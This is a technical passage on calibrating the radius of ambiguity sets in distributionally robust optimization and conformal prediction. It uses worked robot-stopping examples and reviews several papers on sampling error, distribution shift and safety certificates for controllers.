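Even a ball that contains the truth gives a false certificate if the computer underestimates the worst case. For a loss of known steepness there is a simple safe formula. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit change in Z, then for every distribution in a Wasserstein ball of radius r,

expected loss ≤ sample mean + L × r.

This follows from the definition of the distance, since moving probability an average distance of r can change the average loss by at most L times r. The robot's stopping distance at 2 m/s is 2/(4 − w), which is steepest at w = 3, where L = 2. The mean in the log is 0.55 m, so a radius of 0.74 gives a bound of 0.55 + 2 × 0.74, or about 2.04 m. But if w never exceeds 3, no stop takes more than 2 m, so the designer could have had a better bound without collecting any data.

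Much of this waste comes from using the greatest steepness everywhere. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn start from a more precise formula. For any price λ ≥ 0 on moving probability, the expected loss is at most

λr + the average over the data of max over z of [ ℓ(z) − λ|z − zᵢ| ],

where zᵢ is a logged value and z is any value that it could move to. At λ = 0.5, moving a dry stop from 0 to 3 adds 1.5 m to its stopping distance and costs 1.5, so it gains nothing. Moving a wet stop from 2 to 3 adds 1 m and costs 0.5. The bound is 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.5, or about 0.97 m, less than half the simple one. No other price does better, and λ = 2 gives the simple bound again.

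A poor choice of λ only makes this bound looser, but an incomplete search over z can make it too low, as can a search for bad distributions like Wen and Yang's. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn avoid the search by turning the whole problem into a convex program, which standard software can solve reliably. This works when the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions and the possible values form a closed convex set. For other losses, a version of the program still gives an upper bound.

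If the loss depends on a neural network or an unmeasured physical response, its steepness L may be uncertain too. The value chosen for L is then another assumption, and if it is too small, the simple bound is invalid even when the ball contains the true distribution.

### Sampling error and distribution shift

The third premise, that the future follows the same distribution as the data, is the one more data can't help with. Suppose somebody polishes the warehouse floor after the designer collected the log, so that wet stops now have w = 3 instead of 2. With 10% of stops still wet, the new distribution is at Wasserstein distance 0.1 from the old one, and the mean stopping distance rises from 0.55 m to 0.65 m. The table shows the 95% certificates the designer would have computed before the polishing, assuming longer logs have the same mix of dry and wet stops.

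| Stops in the log | 95% radius (m/s²) | Certified mean stopping distance (m) | Still true after polishing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.97 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.66 | Yes |
| 3,000 | 0.074 | 0.62 | No |
| 100,000 | 0.013 | 0.56 | No |

The balls built from small logs still contain the new distribution only because their radii happen to be larger than the shift. With more than about 1,660 stops, the ball no longer contains it. A designer who collects more data and shrinks the radius as the formula allows therefore gets a certificate that is false for the new floor, even though it is more accurate for the old one.

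The radius formulas measure *sampling error*, the difference between a finite log and the distribution that produced it. A *distribution shift* is a difference between that distribution and the one the system encounters in use, and its size does not depend on N. Kuhn and colleagues do not cover guarantees under distribution shift in their survey.

*Conformal-DRO* (2026) relaxes the assumption of one fixed distribution by treating the distribution behind each future outcome as random. Using only observed outcomes, it builds a set that contains the next distribution with a stated probability. This could allow for a floor that keeps varying from day to day as it did before. It would cover the first time the floor is polished only if the theorem's assumptions linking past and future still held.

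If the designer knows that the distribution in use is at most a distance s from the one behind the data, she can add s to the radius. By the triangle inequality, a ball of radius r + s around the log contains the new distribution whenever a ball of radius r contains the old one, so the coverage is at least as high as before. With 3,000 stops and s = 0.1, the radius is 0.174 and the certificate is 0.69 m, which is true on the polished floor. With 100,000 stops, r falls to 0.013 but s is still 0.1, and someone who knows how polishing changes the floor has to supply it.

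## Sizing the set by its effect on the decision

The designer needs the certificate to be at least as high as the true expected loss of the decision she chooses. Coverage, meaning that the ambiguity set contains the true distribution, guarantees this but isn't necessary. It is enough for the set to contain some distribution under which that decision does at least as badly as it does under the true one. Sizing the set for this weaker requirement can give a much smaller radius.

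### One average instead of five probabilities

Suppose the warehouse robot has logged 500 stops at 2 m/s, 100 on each of five floors. It stops in 0.5 m on the dry floor, 0.67 m on the damp, 1.0 m on the wet, 1.33 m on the oily and 2.0 m on the icy, so its average stopping distance is 1.10 m. The likelihood-ratio limit gave a relative-entropy radius of 9.49/1000 for covering all five probabilities. The worst average stopping distance within that radius is 1.18 m.

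The figure 9.49 is for four degrees of freedom, but the average stopping distance is only one number. Among all distributions with the true average, one has the smallest relative entropy from the log. Owen showed in 1988 that 2N times this smallest relative entropy approaches a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, however many categories there are. The 95% value of that distribution is 3.84, and 2N is 1000, so the radius falls to 0.00384. Whenever the smallest relative entropy is within this radius, the ball contains a distribution with the true average, so the certificate can't be lower than the true average.

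The 95% here is the probability that the true average lies between the lowest and highest averages in the ball. The true average exceeds the upper limit only about 2.5% of the time, so a designer who cares only about that limit has 97.5% confidence in it. If 95% is enough, she can use 2.71 instead of 3.84.

| Radius | What the ball covers | Certificate | Chance that the ball contains the true distribution |
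|---|---|---|---|
| 9.49/1000 | All five probabilities, with 95% probability | 1.18 m | 95% |
| 3.84/1000 | One decision's average loss, from above and below, with 95% probability | 1.15 m | 57% |
| 2.71/1000 | One decision's average loss, from above only, with 95% probability | 1.14 m | 39% |

The smallest ball misses the true distribution more than half the time, but its certificate is still valid 95% of the time. All these percentages are large-sample approximations.

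### When the data also choose the decision

The one-degree radius applies when the designer fixed the decision before seeing the log. Suppose she uses the log to choose among 20 types of tyre, each of which grips the five floors differently. If she allows each type a 0.25% chance of error, the total chance of error is at most 5%. The chi-squared value is then 7.88 and the radius is 0.0079, still below the four-degree radius of 0.0095, which covers all five probabilities. With more than about 48 types, the four-degree radius is smaller, and it is valid for any number of types.

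Speed limits are easier because the stopping distance at any speed is the same uncertain quantity multiplied by the speed squared, so a valid bound for one speed gives a valid bound for all of them. The radius therefore depends on how differently the decisions respond to the uncertainty, as well as on how many there are. *From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) describes how Lam used Owen's theorem in 2016 to size the ball in general. With Lam's radius, the predicted loss is at least the true loss for every decision at once, with a probability that approaches the chosen level as the amount of data grows.

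In *Near-Optimal Ambiguity sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gupta measured how much larger the usual sets are than they need to be. The guarantee is Bayesian, so its probability concerns the unknown distribution given the data. For large samples, there is a smallest convex set that meets this guarantee, and sets built as confidence regions are larger by a factor that grows with the square root of the dimension. Similarly, in the robot example with five floors, the ball that covers all the probabilities is about 1.9 times as wide as it needs to be for a 95% bound on one average. With 59,049 categories, it is about 150 times as wide as it needs to be.

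A set can also have full coverage without being small. Schuurmans and Patrinos (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets*, point out that a ball of the usual kind limits errors in every direction, although only some errors raise the worst-case loss. Their set limits one direction. It contains every distribution under which a candidate decision's average loss is at most α, where

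α = average loss in the data + (largest possible loss − smallest) × √(ln(1/β)/(2N)).

Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that this set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β at any sample size. For the robot, with β = 5%, α is 1.10 + 1.5 × 0.055, or about 1.18 m. The relative-entropy ball of radius 0.041, which is also valid at every sample size, gives an α of 1.26 m.

The designer has to fix the candidate decision without using the data that determine α, for example by splitting the log in two. If she later prefers another decision, the set still gives a valid certificate for it, but the certificate may be very loose because the set hardly restricts distributions that are bad only for the new decision.

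### Escaping the dimension

The same reasoning helps even more with Wasserstein balls, because in high dimensions the radius needed to contain the true distribution shrinks extremely slowly as data grows. To bound one decision's expected loss, the ball only has to reach the nearest distribution with the same expected loss as the true one. Statisticians call this distance a Wasserstein profile function, and a high quantile of it can serve as the radius.

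A buyer of electricity who orders fixed amounts w for each of the next day's 24 hours has a simple version of this problem. The cost is linear in the prices. If the prices can take any value, the worst expected cost in a Wasserstein ball of radius r is exactly

average cost in the data + r × ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. Suppose that the 24 prices are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of $10, and that the buyer has 400 days of data. For a single plan fixed in advance, a radius of 0.82 gives a 95% upper bound. To cover every possible plan at once, the radius must be at least the length of the error in the 24 average prices, which is below 3.0 with 95% probability.

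A ball of radius 3 almost certainly excludes the true distribution. A new day's 24 prices are typically more than $40 from those of the nearest day on record, so the true distribution is at least that far from the empirical one in Wasserstein distance. But the certificate is still valid for every plan, and its radius is proportional to 1/√N, as in one dimension.

This argument depends on the form of the loss and the range of possible outcomes. If prices can't exceed a cap and the recorded prices are already close to it, the worst distribution can't raise them much, so a given radius adds less than r × ‖w‖ and may not be enough. With a curved loss, the amount the radius adds also varies with the decision and the data. General results that don't depend on the dimension therefore need conditions on the loss and on how varied the decisions are.

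### How fast the radius can shrink

For a fixed decision with a linear loss, the certificate differs from the true expected loss for two reasons. The sample average has a random error proportional to 1/√N, and the Wasserstein ball adds a margin proportional to its radius. Whether the certificate becomes more or less reliable as data accumulate depends on which shrinks faster. The table shows three ways of shrinking the margin, starting from one that gives 95% confidence at 500 samples.

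| The radius is proportional to | Margin at N = 50,000, in standard errors | Certificate valid at N = 50,000 | Limit as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/N | 0.16 | 57% of the time | 50% |
| 1/√N | 1.64 | 95% of the time | 95% |
| 1/N^(1/4) | 5.2 | Over 99.9999% of the time | 100% |

Only a radius that shrinks at the rate 1/√N keeps a chosen confidence level. If it shrinks faster, the certificate eventually gives no protection. If it shrinks more slowly, the certificate is almost always valid, but the margin becomes many times the sampling error. Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, prove a related result, that the limiting distribution of the optimal value depends on how fast the radius shrinks. They relate this to 2023 work by Blanchet and Shapiro. For relative entropy, the corresponding rate is 1/N, because the margin is proportional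 to the square root of the radius.

Van Parys and colleagues reach a different answer because they require a stronger guarantee. They define disappointment as the event that a decision's true expected loss exceeds its predicted loss, and they require the probability of disappointment to fall at least as fast as e^(−rN), whatever the true distribution is. Among all continuous ways of turning the data into a predicted loss that meet this requirement, including ones unrelated to robustness, exactly one gives the lowest predictions. Its prediction is the worst expected loss over a relative-entropy ball of radius r around the data.

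The proof uses Sanov's theorem, by which the probability of data that look like Q when the truth is P is roughly e^(−N × D), where D is the relative entropy Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ). If D is at most r, the ball around the data contains P and there is no disappointment. Data further away than r have a probability of roughly e^(−rN) or less, as required. If some other method predicts a lower loss for data that look like Q, then some distribution less than r away from Q has a higher expected loss than the method predicts. Under that distribution, the probability of such data is greater than e^(−rN), so the method fails the requirement.

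The radius here is the required rate at which disappointment becomes rare, so it doesn't shrink as data accumulate. A designer who chose r = 0.0095 would get a certificate about 7.5 cm above the robot's average even after a million stops. Van Parys and colleagues say that their ball isn't a confidence region. Their result covers independent samples from a finite list of outcomes. It establishes how fast disappointment becomes rare but doesn't give its probability after 500 stops.

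### The radius as a tuning parameter

Many designers choose the radius by trying several values and keeping the one that works best. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, studied what a small amount of robustness does to a decision's reward on new data. Their parameter δ plays the part of the radius, with δ = 0 meaning no robustness. For a smooth φ-divergence and small δ, the worst-case reward is approximately

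average reward − δ/(2φ″(1)) × variance of the reward.

Robust optimization therefore comes close to maximizing the average reward while penalizing its variance. Small changes to the decision with the highest expected reward barely affect that reward, but they can noticeably reduce the variance, which usually isn't flat at that point. With unlimited data, the loss in expected reward is proportional to δ² and the reduction in variance to δ. With finite data, the expected reward can even rise slightly.

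Gotoh and colleagues tested this on ten American industry portfolios, using 50 monthly returns from 1968 to 1972. They drew new samples of 50 months from the data with replacement (the bootstrap), computed the robust portfolio for each sample and each δ, and evaluated these portfolios on the original data. Values of δ between 2 and 5 reduced the variance a lot with little loss in the mean. The usual confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 99% corresponded to δ of 30, 31 and 33, where the loss was substantial. Three later periods of 50 months showed the same trade-off.

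Cross-validation is another common way to tune the radius. The designer splits the data into, say, five parts. For each candidate radius, she computes a decision from four parts and measures its loss on the fifth. She repeats this with each part held out, then picks the radius with the lowest average loss. Gotoh and colleagues object that this ignores the variance. In the portfolio example, choosing by the estimated average alone gives δ = 0, which discards the main benefit of robustness.

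A radius that produces good decisions can still produce a false certificate. This objection is more serious for a safety claim, and it applies to their own method too. At a radius of zero, the certificate is the average loss in the data, which is below the true expected loss about half the time even for a decision fixed in advance. The certificate is false more often if the optimizer picked the decision because its average looked low.

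A good certificate doesn't require coverage, so a tuned radius might be adequate. To get a guarantee, the designer can test the finished decision on data that played no part in choosing it. Suppose she tunes everything on 300 of the robot's 500 stops and keeps the other 200 for the test. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a 95% upper bound on the expected stopping distance, equal to the average over those 200 stops plus 13 cm. The ambiguity set is used only to find a good decision, and the bound holds however she chose the radius, because the decision was fixed before the test.

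### Checking the certificate on held-out batches

*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) tunes the radius for the certificate's accuracy instead of the decision's performance. The method first corrects the set's shape. For each outcome in a calibration sample, it finds the probability that the forecasting model gave to that value or a lower one. If the model is right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are near 1, the model is underestimating high outcomes, so the method stretches the upper part of the forecast. It applies the same correction to every distribution in the Wasserstein ball.

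The correction changes which shifts count as large, so it can lower the certificate without changing the ball's centre or radius. In one worked example, each unit of supply costs 1 and each unit of shortage costs 20. The ordinary and corrected balls are both centred at a demand of 0.8 and have a radius of 0.015. The ordinary ball gives a certificate of 1.00, and the corrected ball gives 0.96.

To choose the radius in their simulations, Zhou and colleagues divided 500 held-out outcomes into 50 batches of ten. They took the smallest radius they tried for which the certificate was at least as large as the batch's average loss in 90% of the batches. They compared the method with ordinary Wasserstein sets under four kinds of forecasting error, repeating each simulation 100 times. The method's decisions were consistently better when the forecasting model assumed the wrong shape, such as a single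 bell curve for demand that has a rare second peak. When the only error was a shift in the average, retraining the model eventually did about as well.

A certificate that covers most batch averages can be higher or lower than the true expected loss. For the robot's stopping distances, a certificate that exceeds 90% of ten-stop averages is about 1.32 m, far above the true average of 1.10 m, because averages of ten stops vary so much. Rare disasters can make the certificate too low. Suppose that 1% of stops cause a loss of 100 and the rest cause none. The expected loss is 1, but 90.4% of ten-stop batches contain no disaster, so a certificate of zero would pass the same 90% test.

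The number of batches matters too. Even for a single radius fixed in advance, passing 45 of 50 batches is compatible with a long-run pass rate of only about 80%. Trying several radii and keeping the first that passes weakens the evidence further.

Zhou and colleagues also prove a separate, stronger guarantee for outcomes in a known range. The corrected set contains the true distribution with a chosen probability if its radius equals the width of the range times the sum of two error bounds, one for the estimated correction and one for representing the forecast by finitely many scenarios. A designer who can justify both bounds gets this guarantee, but the experiments didn't use this radius. In a study of power cuts in Indianapolis, the team instead adjusted the radius each month according to how often the certificate had held over the previous year. The calibration data in that study also overlapped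 with the forecasting model's training data, so the theorem's assumption of independent calibration data didn't hold.

### Learning a radius for each situation

A fixed radius may be too large in calm conditions and too small in turbulent ones. Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained a neural network to choose a new radius each day for a portfolio of 20 American shares. A second network generated seven scenarios for the next day's returns, which formed the centre of the set. Training rewarded good investment results, penalized large radii, and pushed the radius towards a size that would exceed 90% of forecasting errors.

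| Method, over 515 test days | Annual return | Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast with no robustness | −25.2% | −0.74 | None |
| Past returns, fixed radius | 4.6% | 0.37 | 7.9 |
| Forecast, fixed radius | 27.5% | 1.34 | 35.4 |
| Forecast, learned radius | 26.3% | 1.30 | 24.3 |

Robustness made a very large difference to the forecasting methods, but learning the radius didn't improve the overall return. The average loss on the worst 5% of days was slightly smaller with a learned radius, at 2.64% against 2.66%. These results come from one group of shares and one train-test split, so such small differences are weak evidence of which method is better.

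The learned radius exceeded the forecasting error on only 75.5% of days, against a target of 90%, so it fell short on about 126 days instead of the expected 52. Guo attributes the shortfall to the training, which traded coverage for performance and a smaller radius, and recommends a conformal correction when strict risk control is needed. Even 90% would not have been coverage in the earlier sense, because it concerns single days' returns, not the distribution that produced them. When Guo removed the part of the training that tied the radius to forecasting errors, the radius dropped to 1, coverage fell to zero and the portfolio lost 10.6% a year.

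### Radii for safety claims

For a safety claim, the loss is often 1 if the robot hits the shelf and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected loss is the probability of a collision. Suppose the robot makes 500 stops without a collision. The one-degree radius of 2.71/1000 then gives an upper limit of 0.27% on that probability. But the oily-floor problem arises again here. If the true probability is just above 0.27%, 26% of 500-stop logs contain no collisions and so give a limit that is too low. The real confidence is therefore at most 74%, not 95%. An exact calculation gives a 95% limit of 0.60%, since 0.994⁵⁰⁰ is about 5%.

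Large-sample radii are thus least reliable for failures too rare to appear in the data, which is where safety engineers most need them. The calibrations based on Owen's theorem suit averages of common, moderate losses, and the rate result of Van Parys and colleagues doesn't give a probability for any particular log. A safety claim needs a bound that holds at the actual sample size and for the decision the designer chose. The cost-aware set with Hoeffding's inequality and an exact test on held-out data both provide such a bound, as does the proven radius of Zhou and colleagues if its error bounds are justified. The exact test is by far the most useful of these for rare collisions, because after 500 stops without a collision, Hoeffding's inequality certifies only that the collision rate is at most 5.5%.

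Bootstrap tuning, cross-validation, held-out batches and learned radii are ways to find decisions that perform well on average or vary less. A safety case can use a decision found this way, but the guarantee has to come from a separate test.

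## Sets built by conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's errors on held-out data into a set that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. It doesn't require a limit on the distribution's tails or the unknown constants that made the Wasserstein coverage radius hard to compute. It mainly assumes that the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, which a robot can easily violate by acting on its own predictions.

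### From errors to a bound

Suppose the warehouse robot has a learned model that predicts the braking shortfall w from the load and a moisture sensor. The designer turns its errors into a disturbance set in three steps:

1. She runs the model on 99 stops that played no part in its training. The score for each stop is the actual shortfall minus the predicted one, since only underestimates are dangerous.
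2. She sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. She takes the 95th smallest, say 0.3 m/s², as the bound.

At the next stop, the disturbance set contains every shortfall up to the predicted value plus 0.3. If the model predicts 0.7, the upper bound on w is 1, and the robot brakes two-thirds of a metre from the shelf.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) gives the short proof that this works. If the next stop's score and the other 99 are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any place in the sorted list of 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the bound. For n scores and an error rate α, the required rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. A 95% bound therefore needs at least 19 scores. With fewer, the required rank exceeds the number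 of scores, and the method gives an infinite bound.

The choice of score fixes the set's shape, and the calibration fixes its radius. A designer who also wants to learn the shape from data can choose it on one part of the data and calibrate the radius on another, as Chumpitaz-Flores, Duong and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Which Directions Matter?*

### What the 95% covers

The 95% is an average over both the calibration data and the next stop. If many designers each logged 99 stops, their bounds would cover 95% of future stops on average. But about 44% of the designers would have a bound that covers less than 95%, and one in 20 would have a bound that covers less than 91%.

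Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measured how coverage varies with the calibration sample for an image classifier. They calibrated it 1,000 times, each on a different random sample of 1,000 pictures, with a coverage target of 90%. Average coverage was 90.1%, but only 54.7% of the samples gave a bound that reached 90%. A designer who wants to be confident in her own bound has to use a higher-ranked calibration score. With 99 scores, the 98th smallest gives at least 95% confidence that the bound covers at least 95% of future stops.

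Neither version guarantees 95% coverage in each state of the system. If 10% of stops are on a wet floor, a bound that holds on every dry stop but only half of the wet ones still has 95% coverage overall. Long and colleagues note that an exact guarantee for every possible input is generally impossible without assumptions about the distribution.

### Bounds for long runs

A controller that relies on a new prediction at every step needs all of its bounds to hold. With 95% coverage at each of 50 steps, a run has 2.5 misses on average. If the misses were independent, fewer than 8% of runs would have none.

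The simplest remedy is to split the permitted 5% evenly over the 50 steps. Each step then gets 0.1%, so its bound needs 99.9% coverage and at least 999 calibration scores. If errors behave differently at different steps, those scores must come from separate runs. With 999 runs, the bound at each step is the largest error seen there, so a single outlier can determine it.

Scoring whole trajectories avoids splitting the 5% across steps. The score for a run is its largest error at any step, so the 95% bound on that score covers all 50 steps together, and the minimum number of runs falls from 999 to 19. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, did this for a simulated robot that steers around obstacles using noisy position measurements. They recorded 500 five-second runs, sampled every 0.02 seconds, and took the 476th smallest of the 500 scores.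 This gave a radius of 0.0742 for the error in the robot's estimate of its own position and velocity. Splitting the 5% over the 251 sampling times would have required at least 5,019 runs.

The saving has drawbacks. Each run of 50 measurements yields only one score, and the radius is the same at every step, so it is wider than necessary whenever errors are small. The radius is also valid only for runs of the length used in calibration.

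A controller that acts between samples needs another assumption about how fast the error can grow between them. Jahanshahi and Chen assume it grows by at most 0.0146 per second. This seems too low for their simulation, where sensor noise of up to 0.1 enters the estimator with a gain of 2 and can change the position error by 0.2 per second. Over 0.02 seconds, the error could therefore grow by 0.004 instead of 0.0003. The difference is small, but calibration at the sampling times can't detect it.

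### A robot arm that recalibrates as it moves

*Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* applies conformal bounds to a Franka Research 3, a seven-joint robot arm, at 1,000 control steps per second. An observer, a small model running alongside the controller, estimates the disturbance from position measurements. To bound how fast the disturbance changes, the software computes its rate of change at each step and takes the 90th percentile of the rates in a sliding window.

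In one experiment, the arm traced a figure of eight, and after 15 seconds the researchers attached a partly filled water bottle to it. The root-mean-square tracking error was 4.1 mm with the observer, compared with 8.7 mm for a neural network that had learned the disturbance and 14.3 mm for a standard controller with no compensation. This result supports the observer rather than the conformal bound, which the tracking controller doesn't use.

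A second experiment did test the bound, by requiring the arm to stay on one side of a virtual wall. The arm crossed the wall without the observer, and also with the observer but no error bound. With the sliding bound, it stayed on the safe side and moved less conservatively than with fixed bounds computed from earlier data.

The 90% guarantee assumes that readings within the window are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter. This assumption failed when the researchers attached the bottle, because the rate of change varied much more afterward. Suppose the window holds 1,000 readings, or one second of data, and every reading after the change is larger than every reading before it. The bound then stays at an old value until more than 10% of the window is new, so it is too small for about 100 steps in a row, just when the arm has picked up an unfamiliar load. The wall experiment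 didn't test such a sudden change, because the disturbance came mainly from errors in the arm's model.

Exchangeability is doubtful even when conditions are steady. Each reading is the difference between two consecutive measurements of the disturbance, so only neighbouring readings share a measurement and its noise.

The researchers conclude that the arm stays safe with probability at least 90%. But their bound has 90% coverage at each step, which allows an average of 100 misses per second. The proof does not rule out a collision after a miss, though one may not occur. Dividing a 10% error rate evenly across the 1,000 steps in one second would require 99.99% coverage per step and at least 9,999 calibration scores.

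### Controllers that change their own errors

A conformal bound describes the model's errors under the controller that collected the data. A new controller built from that bound takes the robot to different states, where the errors may differ. The designer can't avoid this by collecting data with the final controller, because that controller depends on the bound.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct an example in which changing the controller makes a safe system fail in every run. A quantity x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. In the model, x changes at a rate equal to the control input u. The true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model is wrong about the direction in which u moves x. During calibration the controller always applies u = −0.3, which raises x and keeps every run safe. The 90% bound on the model's error is 1.34. A controller designed using the model and this bound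 applies a u of at least 0.84 to keep x from falling below 0. The model's error is then at least 2.5 from the start, and x falls below 0 in every run.

Few engineers would deploy a model with the wrong sign, but the problem also appeared in a less extreme simulation. A robot had to get through a maze of 17 round obstacles, and the bound was meant to cover the model's error throughout at least 90% of runs.

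| Method | Runs in which the bound covered the error | Runs without a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrate after each change of controller | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrate and allow for the next change | 99.8% | 100% |

In the maze, the first two methods didn't meet the target for the error bound, so the proof didn't support a 90% safety claim for them, although the robot never entered the forbidden area. The constructed example shows that safety can also fail when the certificate does.

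Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose the third method, a repair that needs a constant κ, the most that a run's largest error can change when the controller's safety margin changes by one unit. Suppose κ is 0.3, the present margin is 1.0 and the latest calibration gives a bound of 1.2. Raising the margin to 1.2 would change the controller and could increase the errors again. A margin of 1.29 is enough, because the change of 0.29 can add at most 0.09 to the errors, which raises the bound to 1.29. The new margin then covers the required share of runs under the new controller, with a chosen confidence over the calibration data. The first controller, which collects the initial data, has no such guarantee.

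κ is hard to determine because it depends on how sharply the real system responds to small changes in its state and control input, and the system is unknown. The value given by the general formula also grows exponentially with the length of the run. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used κ = 0.3 in the maze, just below 1/3, where their proof that the margins settle down stops working.

Other papers make different assumptions about what happens when a robot's controller changes. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) considers other agents that react to the change. Its method alternates between recalibrating and replanning until the controller no longer shifts the data distribution, and it assumes that the conformal bound changes only gradually with that distribution. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) divides the states into small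 regions and calibrates a bound for each. This helps when a new controller changes how often the robot visits each region, as long as the errors within a region stay much the same. A region that no calibration run reached has no scores, so it has no finite bound.

Jahanshahi and Chen recalibrated until their radius stopped changing. In their example, the control input cancels out of the estimation error, so the errors don't depend on the controller. Engineers who can make the errors independent of the controller avoid the circularity problem.

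### Conformal and Wasserstein radii

The allowance for a new controller is added to the bound, in the same units as the error. A Wasserstein radius works the same way. Conformal prediction instead allows for limited data by moving up the sorted list of scores. Long and colleagues call the first kind of correction a correction to the *value* and the second a correction to the *level*.

With 1,000 scores, a simple conformal method that has to cover 90% of cases with 95% confidence takes the score at about the 93.9% level. A Wasserstein method takes the score at the 90% level and adds a radius. Dividing the rise in level by the density of scores around the 90% point gives roughly the equivalent radius. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the density is 1, and a rise of 0.039 corresponds to a radius of 0.039. If they follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the density at the 90%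 point is 0.1, and the same rise corresponds to a radius of about 0.39. The exact figure is nearer 0.5, because the density keeps falling above the 90% point.

Such a radius doesn't guarantee that the ball contains the true distribution. It guarantees one point on that distribution, much as the smaller radii for a single decision guaranteed one average. For full coverage, Long and colleagues use a strict version of the Wasserstein distance, equal to the furthest that any probability has to move. With K scores and confidence 1 − β, their radius is

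(1/m) × √(ln(2/β)/(2K)),

where m is the lowest density anywhere in the range of scores. If scores are ten times sparser somewhere in that range than at the 90% point, this radius is more than ten times the converted conformal one. The designer also has to know m, which the data alone can't establish. In return, the bound holds for every distribution in the ball.

Wasserstein bounds are finite for any number of scores, whereas the tightest conformal method that Long and colleagues tested needs at least 29 scores to guarantee 90% coverage with 95% confidence, and 2,995 to guarantee 99.9% coverage with the same confidence. But a finite bound can still be too wide to be useful. With one score drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the guaranteed radius is 1.36, which is larger than the whole range.

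Tuned radii did better in simulations by Long and colleagues. With 1,000 scores, Wasserstein bounds were 3% to 10% too high, compared with 4% to 22% for the simple conformal method. They could check that these radii were large enough because they knew the true distributions. A designer who doesn't know those distributions has no guarantee for a tuned radius, so conformal prediction is the better default when conditions stay the same.

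### A second radius for distribution shift

The designer has to add a separate allowance for conditions that change after calibration, as with the Wasserstein coverage radius. An allowance of η is enough for either bound if the change moves no part of the score distribution by more than η. The repair for changing controllers is an example, with η given by κ.

Long and colleagues tested the idea on 49,787 vehicle trajectories from nuScenes, a driving dataset. A model predicted where each vehicle would be in six seconds by assuming constant speed and heading. They set a target of 90%, calibrated on vehicles driving straight, and tested on turning ones.

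| Method | Radius around the predicted position (m) | Average coverage of turning vehicles | Calibration samples that reached 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 20.3 | 66.9% | 0% |
| Conformal, plus 8 m for shift | 31.1 | 91.8% | 96.6% |
| Wasserstein, plus 8 m for shift | 31.5 | 92.3% | 99.1% |

The 8 m was enough in practice, but the theorem didn't apply because part of the distribution moved by at least 9.5 m. The 90th-percentile error rose from 20.2 m for straight driving to 29.7 m for turning. The conformal bound still held because its correction for limited data happened to add about another 3 m. Moving from Boston to Singapore changed the 90th-percentile error by only 0.2 m, so a designer who expected the change of city to matter more than the change of manoeuvre would have chosen η badly.

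*Risk-controlling Prediction with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Iutzeler and Mazoyer, 2025) uses a single Wasserstein radius for both sampling error and distribution shift. The Wasserstein ball contains distributions over both the model's inputs and its outcomes, so when the model has many inputs, the part of the radius that accounts for sampling error shrinks slowly as the sample grows.

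Distributions in a φ-divergence ball can change the probabilities of the scores but not their values, so the designer has to raise the coverage level used for calibration. Within a relative-entropy radius of 0.041, an event with a 1% chance can become one with a 5% chance. To keep 95% coverage throughout that ball, she needs 99% coverage under the calibration distribution. With 99 calibration scores, she has to use the largest as the bound, and any larger radius requires more data. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that uses bounds widened in this way and overrides the controller if the worst case within them violates the requirements.

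Another approach gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. Instead of a radius, it needs the ratio between the probability densities under the new and calibration conditions. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), such ratios and divergences are difficult to evaluate, particularly with many variables, and this is a serious obstacle to using these methods in practice.

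### Adjusting the bound after each miss

Adaptive conformal methods do not need a shift radius because they correct the bound as errors arrive. The best-known rule, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, keeps a working miss rate *a* and sets the bound at the 1 − *a* quantile of past scores. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.01, *a* rises by 0.0005 after each hit and falls by 0.0095 after each miss, so it stays level when there is one miss for every 19 hits.

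If a reaches zero or less, the bound becomes infinite and a miss is impossible, so a can never fall below −0.0095. Starting from a = 0.05, there can be at most 0.05T + 6 misses in T steps, for any data. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) describes the resulting sets as valid under unknown and changing distributions, without exchangeability. "Valid" here refers to this limit on the long-run average miss rate.

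Suppose the warehouse robot has 900 hits in a row on a dry floor, which raises the working miss rate to 0.5 and lowers the bound to the median of past scores. If the floor then becomes wet, the robot can have 53 misses in a row without exceeding the limit. The rule then gives an infinite bound on the shortfall, and no stopping distance is long enough to cover that. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues accordingly say that adaptive methods generally don't provide probabilistic guarantees for control.

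## Assumed bounds on an unknown function

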